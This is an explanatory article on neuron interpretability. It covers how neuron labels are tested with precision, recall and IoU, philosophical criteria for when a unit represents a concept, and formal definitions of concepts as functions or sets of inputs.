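# Formal definitions of what a neuron represents, and tests of neuron explanations

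## Neurons, activations and the labels put on them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that govern the arithmetic, and nobody writes down what the intermediate results mean. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One of their oldest methods is to take a single neuron, see which inputs activate it, and give it a label such as "dog detector". The label is a claim about how the neuron behaves on all inputs, including those nobody has looked at. To check the claim, researchers need to know what the neuron outputs and what would count as a mismatch.

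### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

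The previous layer's numbers depend in turn on the photograph or sentence given to the network, so the whole calculation is a function from that input to a number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any such function inside a network. A neuron is a unit, and so is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of the activations of a whole layer. One way to find a direction for stripes, described in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), is to show the network pictures with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations, and use the classifier's weights as the direction.

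A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in a layer's activations without being given a list of concepts. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero on any given input. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and its coefficient the feature's activation.

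Researchers became interested in directions and SAE features largely because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this as the reason researchers have increasingly turned from neurons to other units. A one-word label for a polysemantic neuron may be right about some of the inputs that activate it but not cover the rest. SAE features tend to be less polysemantic.

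### One input, many activations

In most networks in use, a neuron has several activations for each input. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same set of weights at every position of the picture, which produces a map of activations. According to Feucht and Bau, some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it, while others call the filter that produces the map a neuron.

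Language models raise the same problem with text. They split a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector h. The neurons that researchers usually label are in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which compute σ(W₁h + b₁), where W₁ is the matrix of weights, b₁ is a vector of constants and σ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of the result is one neuron's activation. The block computes this for every token, so each neuron has twenty activations for a sentence of twenty tokens.

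One remedy is pooling, which condenses the many values into one. The pooling method can matter a good deal. Suppose a channel produces a map of 7 by 7 positions. On a photograph with one small dog, the map reads 9.8 at a single position and zero elsewhere. On a photograph of a shaggy carpet, it reads 0.5 everywhere. The dog photograph ranks higher by the maximum, 9.8 to 0.5, but the carpet ranks higher by the average, 0.5 to 0.2. Two researchers who sort the same photographs by these two numbers will see different images at the top, and may well give the channel different names.

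In practice, the choice often depends on the architecture. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the average over positions for ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it uses the activations at one extra token that stands for the whole image. For language models, it uses single words as inputs and takes the activations at the last token.

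The other remedy is to treat each position as a separate case. Network Dissection, a method for labelling the channels of vision networks, does this. In the version Feucht and Bau describe, it marks the parts of each image where a channel's activation is in its top 1% and compares them with the parts where a separate segmentation model finds a concept such as "snow". For text, each case is a token in its context.

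### Naming a neuron by its top inputs

Researchers usually name a neuron by running a large collection of inputs through the network, sorting them by the neuron's activation, and writing down what the top ten or twenty have in common. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan proposed a variant that doesn't need the collection. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

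For language models, the reading and naming are now largely automatic. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two such procedures, both of which still start from the highest activations. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing units, appear to come from a language model that reads the top-activating passages with a score beside each token, for instance 0 for "feature" and 10 for "most". The other procedure, MaxAct*, stores the 1,000 highest activations of a feature, draws 15 passages from them and brackets the activating tokens.

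A label can fit all the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong. For example, a unit might respond to animals on grass, in a collection of 1,000 photographs where most of the animals on grass happen to be dogs. If the ten photographs with the highest activations all show dogs on lawns, a researcher could label the unit "dog" and find nothing in those ten to contradict it. But the unit does not respond to a dog on a sofa, and it does respond to a sheep in a meadow.

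*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Each set on its own would have supported a confident label.

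The same researchers also tested how easily people see patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both found a shared pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, both also found a shared pattern in 27 of the 33 top-activating sets for random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Across four collections of text, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The samples are small, but they show that a shared pattern among top inputs is weak evidence for a label.

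### Counting hits and misses

The remedy is to look at the other inputs too. This requires a probing dataset, a collection of inputs for which we know both the unit's activation and whether the concept is present. It also requires a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues set it so that a fixed share of inputs, for example the top 5%, lies above it. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, the top 5% is 50 photographs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show a dog, and 30 of these are among the 50.

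| | Dog present | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Unit not active | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If we treat the unit as a dog detector, its precision is the fraction of its firings that are for dogs, which is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Its recall is the fraction of all dogs that it fires for, which is 30 out of 100, or 0.30.

The F1 score and intersection over union (IoU) each combine precision and recall into one number that is low when either is low. In this example, a = 30 inputs activate the unit and show the concept, b = 20 activate it without showing the concept, and c = 70 show the concept without activating it. Precision is a / (a + b) and recall is a / (a + c). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2a / (2a + b + c) and gives 60 / 150 = 0.40. IoU divides the number of inputs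 that do both by the number that do at least one, a / (a + b + c), which gives 30 / 120 = 0.25.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). It rises whenever IoU rises, so ranking labels by either measure gives the same order. None of the four measures uses the 880 photographs in which the neuron is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

If 60 photographs fit the label "animal on grass" and 48 of them activate the unit, precision is 48 / 50 = 0.96, recall is 48 / 60 = 0.80, F1 is about 0.87 and IoU is about 0.77. Both labels fit all of the top ten photographs, so those ten can't distinguish between the labels, but the full table clearly does.

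These figures depend on the threshold. If only the top 1% of photographs count as active, only the ten dogs on lawns remain. The precision of "dog" rises to 1.00, while its recall and IoU both fall to 0.10. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) needs no threshold because it uses the whole ranking of activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example that shows what scores well on each measure. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pet" neuron responds to the first three.

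| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

"Pet" and "animal" both get perfect precision, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, so precision doesn't penalize a label for being too broad. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but still get perfect recall. "Pet" scores higher than all three other labels on F1 and IoU.

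Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way around from the table above. The table treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, while they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Their recall is therefore the table's precision, and their precision is the table's recall. Papers use both conventions, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper follows. F1 and IoU are the same under both.

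In many studies, human raters see the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a proposed label fits them. As the table shows, this estimates the detector's precision at a very high threshold. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that it does not show whether the label fits inputs that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether all inputs that match the label make the neuron fire.

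Generating new inputs from the label can close the second gap. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give the label to an image generator and measure the share of the resulting pictures that push the neuron into the top 1% of its usual activations. This share estimates recall on synthetic pictures. For neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the first activated the neuron 26% of the time, and pictures of the second 98%. On ResNet-50, labels from six earlier methods averaged between 45% and 58%. The new method reached 73%, or 86% after discarding labels that scored below average.

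### The demand for claims that can fail

Before most of these tests existed, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability needed them and that the field relied too much on intuition. They argued that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it, and that without numbers it is easy to pick examples that suit one's view. Showing the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly encourages three assumptions: that these inputs are typical of what the neuron does, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, and that the whole network works the way the neuron does.

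Leavitt and Morcos cite a thought experiment by Ferenc Huszár against the first. A neuron might respond to images of random noise, yet a search for its ideal input could end in a plain grey square, which looks nothing like noise. They cite experiments on networks against the other two. Switching off a language model's well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos had trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that favour particular classes. The classifiers largely did without such neurons, and some performed better.

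They propose stating hypotheses that an experiment could contradict, and they show how to strengthen one. No experiment could contradict "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function", because "foundation" has no definite meaning. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little without a baseline. A better version predicts that ablating such neurons (setting their activations to zero) will reduce test accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons. In that case, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

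By this standard, a label with a good IoU has passed a real but modest test. The two-by-two table can refute the claim "this unit responds to dogs", but it can't show whether the network uses the response.

Six years later, researchers are still making this demand. Barez and colleagues criticise hand-picked examples and missing baselines, and propose a common protocol that includes testing whether a finding holds under a different random seed and whether ablating the component does more harm than ablating random ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, build directly on Leavitt and Morcos, arguing that a claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods, including SAEs, and find that none clearly meets all three requirements. These ratings are judgements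 made in a position paper, not experimental results.

Their main example concerns a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron could fire for exactly these people and cause the masculine article. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it stands for "male", the model only expresses a gender it has been given. On the training data, both labels produce the same two-by-two table, with perfect precision, recall, F1 and IoU. Only an input that separates the concepts, such as a man who is not a doctor, can show which label is wrong.

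## What it takes for a neuron to represent something

If a label passes every test of this kind and a neuron in an image classifier is found to fire on pictures of dogs, many researchers would write that the neuron represents dogs. People in machine learning often call any internal activation a representation, and in that sense the claim gives almost no information about the neuron. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually require more, but they disagree about how much.

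### Information, usefulness, format and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four conditions that a definition of representation can place on an internal state.

The weakest requirement is that the unit's state carries information, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. In the table of 1,000 photographs above, our uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog is 0.47 bits before we look at the unit, which is the entropy of a 10% chance. Once we know whether the unit is active, 0.41 bits remain on average. The difference, a small but nonzero 0.06 bits, is the mutual information between the unit and the concept.

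A definition can also require that the information be useful for the system's goals. Information about dogs is useful to a network that identifies dog breeds but nearly useless to one that sorts photographs into sunny and cloudy. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find the food, but it does help if the rat decides to climb out.

The information must also be in a format that later layers can easily use. Suppose a neuron outputs exactly 2 for every dog, and either 0 or 4 for everything else. We can identify every dog photograph from its activation, but no single threshold separates the dogs from the rest. A later layer would need several extra neurons to pick out the middle value. Researchers usually call a format usable if a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, can extract the information.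 The retina is the classic example of a format that isn't usable in this sense, because its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs many more steps of processing to extract it.

Finally, a definition can require that the system use the information. If all of the dog neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its activation doesn't affect the output, even if the information it carries is useful and readable.

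### Three levels

Baker and colleagues sort existing definitions into three levels, according to which of these requirements each definition includes. They think the levels suit different questions, and don't consider a higher level more correct.

At Level 1, representations are information. Any non-constant function of the input represents the input, so the dog neuron represents dogs, and so does a neuron that fires only slightly more often on dogs than on cats. Researchers can therefore study a layer's mathematical properties, such as whether it keeps all the information the task requires and discards the rest, without first agreeing on what a representation is. The evidence is also easy to collect because it consists only of inputs and activations.

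Far too many things qualify as representations under Level 1. Green leaves represent past sunlight, and because statistical dependence is symmetric, the sunlight also represents the leaves. Processing can never add information about the input, so the raw pixels of a photograph represent dogs at least as well as any neuron does. Level 1 also leaves no way for a representation to be wrong. If a neuron fires on dogs and on some sheep, it carries information about "dog or sheep", so its response to a sheep is not a mistake. Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information as anyone else's.

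At Level 2, representations are usable. Researchers typically train a linear decoder on a layer and measure how well it recovers the concept. They can then ask where in the network information about dogs becomes readable, and can explain that the earlier layers add no information but put it into a format that later layers can use. The results show how the network could recognize dogs. Level 2 also allows for errors. If we assume that the neuron's task is to find dogs, firing on a sheep is a mistake, just as it is a mistake when a face-selective brain area responds to an electrical outlet that looks like a face.

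But researchers have to choose the task and the type of decoder, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about either choice. A failed decoder rules out only one format, because the information may be present in another. A decoder can also succeed even if the neuron has no effect on the rest of the network.

At Level 3, representations are states that the system uses, and the evidence usually comes from changing the state and observing the effect. Many parts of a monkey's brain carry information about the direction of moving dots. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement of the direction. By the same standard, changing the dog neuron's activation would have to change how the classifier treats dogs. Researchers can then ask how the network performs the task and which state caused a particular error. They can also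 distinguish misrepresentation from misuse. In a case of misuse, the neuron might fire correctly on a beagle while a later layer wrongly adds its activation to the score for "sheep".

Causal evidence is harder to get, at least in brains, and it doesn't settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain makes the frog snap at small dark moving spots, but they still argue over whether the activity there represents food or small moving things. Level 3 also leaves out states that the system doesn't use yet. For example, a dog neuron that a network doesn't use for its current task might become important after the network is retrained for another task.

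At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse. This informal poll reflects a familiar situation, in which a researcher believes that the network uses a neuron but has evidence only that the neuron's activation correlates with a concept.

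### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns demands like these into conditions that experiments can test. The paper is about language models, but the framework also fits an image classifier.

A system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. We cut the network at some point. The upstream part turns an input s into activations h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output S(s). Z is a property with a fixed set of labels, here "dog" and "no dog". The activations over all the inputs in the task, written h(D), represent Z if three criteria hold:

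- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** S uses this information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, not strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

To check Information, we train a probe g, a small classifier that takes h(s) and returns a probability for each label. The criterion holds if we can find a probe whose average cross-entropy loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold. Mutual information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees high mutual information.

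For a single neuron, h(s) is one number, x, so a linear probe learns only a slope and an offset. Suppose the trained probe gives "dog" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2x)).

| Activation x | Probability of "dog" | Entropy of the prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Checking Use is harder. The idea is to remove the information about dogs, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the information, so Harding uses a set of plausible probes as stand-ins, for instance linear ones that are no larger than they need to be. An intervention a has to make every successful probe in the set less certain about Z:

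H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

The intervention also has to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties almost unchanged. Harding calls an intervention that does both an *ablate* intervention. For input s, the system uses the information if such an intervention makes the output worse in an expected way.

Researchers usually ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero, which doesn't necessarily remove this information. If a picture of a dog gives x = 4, setting x to zero changes the probe's probability of a dog from 98% to 2%. The entropy is 0.13 bits in both cases, so we have replaced one confident signal with its opposite. To remove the information, we would have to set x to 2. The classifier should then be uncertain between, say, a dog and a fox. If it is uncertain between two breeds of dog instead, its output is worse, but not in the way we would expect from losing the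 information we removed.

The requirement to leave other properties alone is especially hard to meet for a single neuron. If x also carries information about fur, any change to x changes the prediction about fur. We can avoid this by treating the whole layer as h, changing only the neuron's entry, and testing probes for other properties that take the whole layer as input. Harding suggests comparing the side effects with those of random interventions of similar size, and also mentions testing on inputs that have one property but not the other, which here could be hairless dogs and furry cats. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

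To test for Misrepresentation, the intervention moves the probes' predictions towards the true label, again without disturbing other properties. If this improves the output in an expected way, h(s) misrepresented Z. Suppose a sheep pushes the neuron to x = 4 and the classifier outputs "sheepdog". Setting x to zero reduces the divergence between the true label and the probe's prediction from 5.8 bits to 0.03. If the classifier now outputs "sheep", the neuron had misrepresented the sheep as a dog. If it still outputs "sheepdog", we should look elsewhere for the cause of the mistake.

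### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but drops the last criterion. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in the circumstances, whether or not it is successful.

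Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain failure, as accurate representation helps explain success. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine on the highways. The outcome depends on the procedure that uses the representation, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone.

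In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a language model to have something like beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents the truth of statements can always assign the wrong truth value to one of them, and a test of use already involves switching the values to see what happens.

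The best argument on Harding's side is that the word "represent" implies that error is possible. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts representations, which may be false, with information in the usual philosophical sense, which is always true. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if a state could represent something only by carrying information in this sense, it could never misrepresent it. Some other notions of information allow for error, but a theory that uses one needs an account of what counts as an error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also hold that anything that can represent must be able to misrepresent.

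Yetman's maps are weaker objections to Harding's criterion than they seem. The criterion requires only that error be possible, not that every failure come from a misrepresentation, and Harding says that a wrong representation usually, though not always, makes performance worse. The reversed compass is a case of misuse, which Baker and colleagues already distinguish from an error in what the state carries. The highway map is harder to answer. Harding could reply that the wrong streets don't matter for driving on highways, but Yetman expects this reply and objects to tying representation to tasks at all.

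The redundancy argument works for truth because we know independently what it is for a statement to be true. It also works for the dog neuron if we have already settled that the neuron is about dogs. But if we infer its content from its responses, as researchers who label neurons do, whatever activates the neuron may count as part of its content, and then it could never misrepresent anything. The criterion rules this out. How much it adds in practice depends on the test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would copy activations from an input that has the property into one that lacks it, and check whether the model then makes the corresponding mistake. This is hard to distinguish from a test of use. Harding would take mistakes that the system already makes and check whether correcting the activation fixes them, which a test of use on successful cases would not show.

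### Representing something for a task

On Harding's account, the neuron represents dogs relative to a task. Yetman objects that this leaves us with a separate fact for each task and loses the explanation the tasks have in common. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, the fact that a network represents dogs should help to explain how it names breeds, counts animals and captions a photograph of a park. Yetman therefore ties representation to behaviour related to the feature in general, but accepts that Harding's choice suits someone designing a particular experiment.

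Harding stipulates the task because philosophers disagree about whether a language model's states can mean anything independently of human interpretation. This lets Harding ask which properties a state represents without first settling that debate. Tying representation to a task also has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, where internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve a task or function. Without the task, it is hard to say which of a neuron's many correlations matter.

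The two positions are fairly close, because D in Harding's definition doesn't have to be narrow and could include every kind of input on which dogs make a difference. A researcher who has tested the neuron only on breed naming should limit the claim to that task. If further tests on counting and captioning give the same result, the researcher can make something like Yetman's general claim.

### Reading a concept off a unit

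A probe can recover a concept that the network never uses. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network and its training data. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process or entity the representation feeds into and whose task it serves. A researcher who sorts photographs by the dog neuron's activation is therefore a user of the neuron, whether or not a later layer is one too.

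Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. If activations at some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there. This doesn't yet show that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Intervening on a direction may reliably make a model more polite, which lets us influence its behaviour, but the direction may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model doesn't normally take.

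Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper uses a verb such as "encodes" to report a probe result, which shows only a correlation. They attribute this mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

A probe may also detect a different concept from the intended one. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that earlier researchers had trained on language models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect a property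 that correlated with truth in the original statements, as many properties would, including being easy to verify online.

The claim that the model *has* the concept is stronger still, because it is about the whole network rather than one neuron. A classifier might still recognize dogs after we remove the dog neuron, if other neurons carry the same signal. A neuron that fires on dogs in photographs might also fail to fire on drawings of dogs, or on dogs seen from behind. For the concept of truth, Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements suggest also checking that the answer stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and that the same decoding method works whether the subject is cities or numbers. Baker and colleagues add that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without understanding anything.

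### Real parts of the network or useful descriptions

Some of these disagreements are about what a label is for. We can require a label to be ontologically faithful, meaning that it picks out something really there in the network's computation, or only instrumentally adequate, meaning that it is good enough for some purpose, such as finding dog photographs or predicting when the classifier will fail.

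Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the more demanding standard. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, the explanation "find a dog, then name the breed" could correctly predict the outputs of a classifier that matches whole pictures to stored examples, but it would describe steps that never occur. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict mechanistic interpretability to what they call ontic explanations, which refer to real entities, but they think an explanation's purpose still matters. Somebody who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than somebody who wants to steer it roughly.

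In 2025, Nanda and colleagues took the pragmatic position that interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks, not by internal measures of quality. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is little evidence of success in new situations unless it also rules out other internal explanations that would have succeeded just as well. For example, a "dog" label may be adequate for a neuron on photographs of lawns, but whether it will work on photographs of sofas depends on what the neuron responds to. Even someone who cares only about usefulness therefore has a reason to care about faithfulness.

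Baker and colleagues think one can ask whether a system really has the structure that a definition attributes to it. They are less interested in whether a state "really is" a representation, since there are several legitimate ways for a state to be one. For the dog neuron, this approach replaces one vague question with several that experiments can address: whether its activation depends on dogs, whether a simple decoder can read it, and whether changing it changes the output.

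### Representing the best-matching concept

Researchers who label neurons by the thousand mostly use a simpler definition. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, state it formally. The neuron is again a function f from inputs to numbers, and a concept is a function c from the same inputs to the probability that the concept is present. A similarity measure sim(f, c) scores how well the two match. Given a set C of candidate concepts, the neuron's concept is the one with the highest score:

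ĉ = argmax sim(f, c), over all c in C

In practice, researchers estimate the score on a probing dataset.

Yan and colleagues choose this definition mainly because it is broad. Many researchers say that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept well, as measured by accuracy, precision, F1 or AUROC. The definition covers all of these metrics, as well as the IoU that Network Dissection uses, because they are all similarity measures. It also applies to any unit, not just neurons.

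Under this definition, labelling also resembles machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, such as the label "dog", while labelling searches for a human concept that matches part of a network. This similarity lets Yan and colleagues use results from learning theory to estimate how far a score on a limited dataset may be from the true score.

On Baker and colleagues' map, the definition belongs at Level 2 when the measure is one of these classification scores. It doesn't belong at Level 1 because a neuron can carry complete information about dogs and still score no better than chance. The neuron that outputs 2 for dogs and 0 or 4 for everything else has an AUROC of 0.5 if the other photographs are split evenly between 0 and 4. The definition doesn't reach Level 3 because f and c are both functions of the input, and the formula doesn't include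 the rest of the network. A dog neuron keeps its score even if we cut all its outgoing connections. In Harding's terms, a high score is evidence of Information but not of Use.

Yan and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a chest X-ray model. The model appears to diagnose pneumonia using a neuron that detects lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings specific to a hospital. A similarity score can show that the label "lung opacity" is wrong if the probing dataset contains images of opaque lungs without the markings.

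The definition allows a neuron to misrepresent its input, because c is specified independently of the neuron, but what counts as an error depends on the candidate concepts in C. Suppose the neuron fires on every dog and every sheep and on nothing else, and "dog" is the best match in C. Then the neuron represents dogs, and its firing on sheep is an error. If we add "dog or sheep" to C, the neuron represents that concept instead and makes no errors.

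## Concepts as sets of inputs

Whether the neuron's response to a sheep is an error therefore depends on what we put into C. So far we have used English words, but a computer can't compare a word with a list of activations. Yan and colleagues point out that papers on neuron labelling usually define a concept as a description that people can understand, such as "shiny blue feather", which is intuitive but not mathematical. To compute a score, researchers have to turn the description into a rule that assigns a value to every input.

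### Three definitions

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, start from a data domain D, which for an image classifier contains every possible image of the right size. They define a neural representation as a function f from D to the real numbers. A concept is a function c from D to {0, 1}, where c(x) is 1 if the input x shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. They describe c as representing how people attribute characteristics to data. One photograph can show several concepts, so the functions for "dog" and "grass" may both equal 1 for the same image.

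In Yan and colleagues' version, where c is a probability, human labels are the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use sets in place of functions. They define a concept as a measurable set of inputs, meaning one with a well-defined probability, and a neuron as the region of inputs that activate it. They study sparse autoencoders, so their inputs are the activation vectors that go into the autoencoder, not the original photographs or sentences.

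| | Neuron | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bykov and colleagues | f: D → ℝ | c: D → {0, 1} |
| Yan and colleagues | f: X → ℝ | c: X → [0, 1] |
| Zhang and colleagues | N = {x : activation of x > 0} | C, a measurable subset of X |

A function c whose values are all 0 or 1 contains the same information as the set C of inputs x with c(x) = 1. We can recover c from C by assigning 1 to the members of C and 0 to all other inputs. In the earlier example with six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), "pet" is the function with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, or equivalently the set of the first three images.

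Once we choose a threshold, we can treat a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it above that threshold, although we lose the difference between weak and strong activations. The cells of the two-by-two table count how the neuron's set N and the concept's set C overlap, and IoU is |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|. Zhang and colleagues also measure the mismatch as the probability that an input falls in the symmetric difference, meaning that it belongs to exactly one of the two sets. Of the 1,000 photographs in the "dog" example, 20 activate the neuron but contain no dog, and 70 contain a dog but don't activate the neuron, so the mismatch is 0.09.

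Because the concept and the inputs that activate a unit are both sets, Zhang and colleagues can prove when the two can match. A ReLU unit in a sparse autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. For a finite collection of inputs, one such unit can match a concept exactly if and only if the convex hull of the concept's members (the smallest convex region that contains them) doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other inputs. The outputs of the earlier neuron, 2 for dogs and 0 or 4 for everything else, don't meet this condition. Two units can still identify the dogs if one is active above 1 and the other below 3, because only dogs activate both. The theorem establishes which units could exist, but training may not find them.

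Computer scientists used "concept" in this sense long before anyone labelled neurons. In 1984 Leslie Valiant published a theory of how a machine could learn a category from examples. According to *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a blog post about Valiant's paper of the same name, a concept in his theory is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of yes-or-no variables. A concept thus picks out some of the 2ᵗ possible combinations of t variables. Later theorists also defined concepts directly as sets of points. The field still calls a family of such functions a concept class. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) uses the class of all conjunctions, which are rules like "has fur and barks", as its introductory example.

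### Where the sets come from

Nobody can write down the value of c for every possible image, so researchers use its values on a probing dataset. They get these values in several ways, each with its own errors.

Bykov and colleagues use human labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its validation set has 50,000 images, 50 in each of 1,000 classes. The classes don't overlap, so a photograph of a beagle with a tennis ball can be labeled "beagle" or "tennis ball", but not both. If it is labeled "beagle", a neuron's correct detection of the tennis ball counts as a false alarm.

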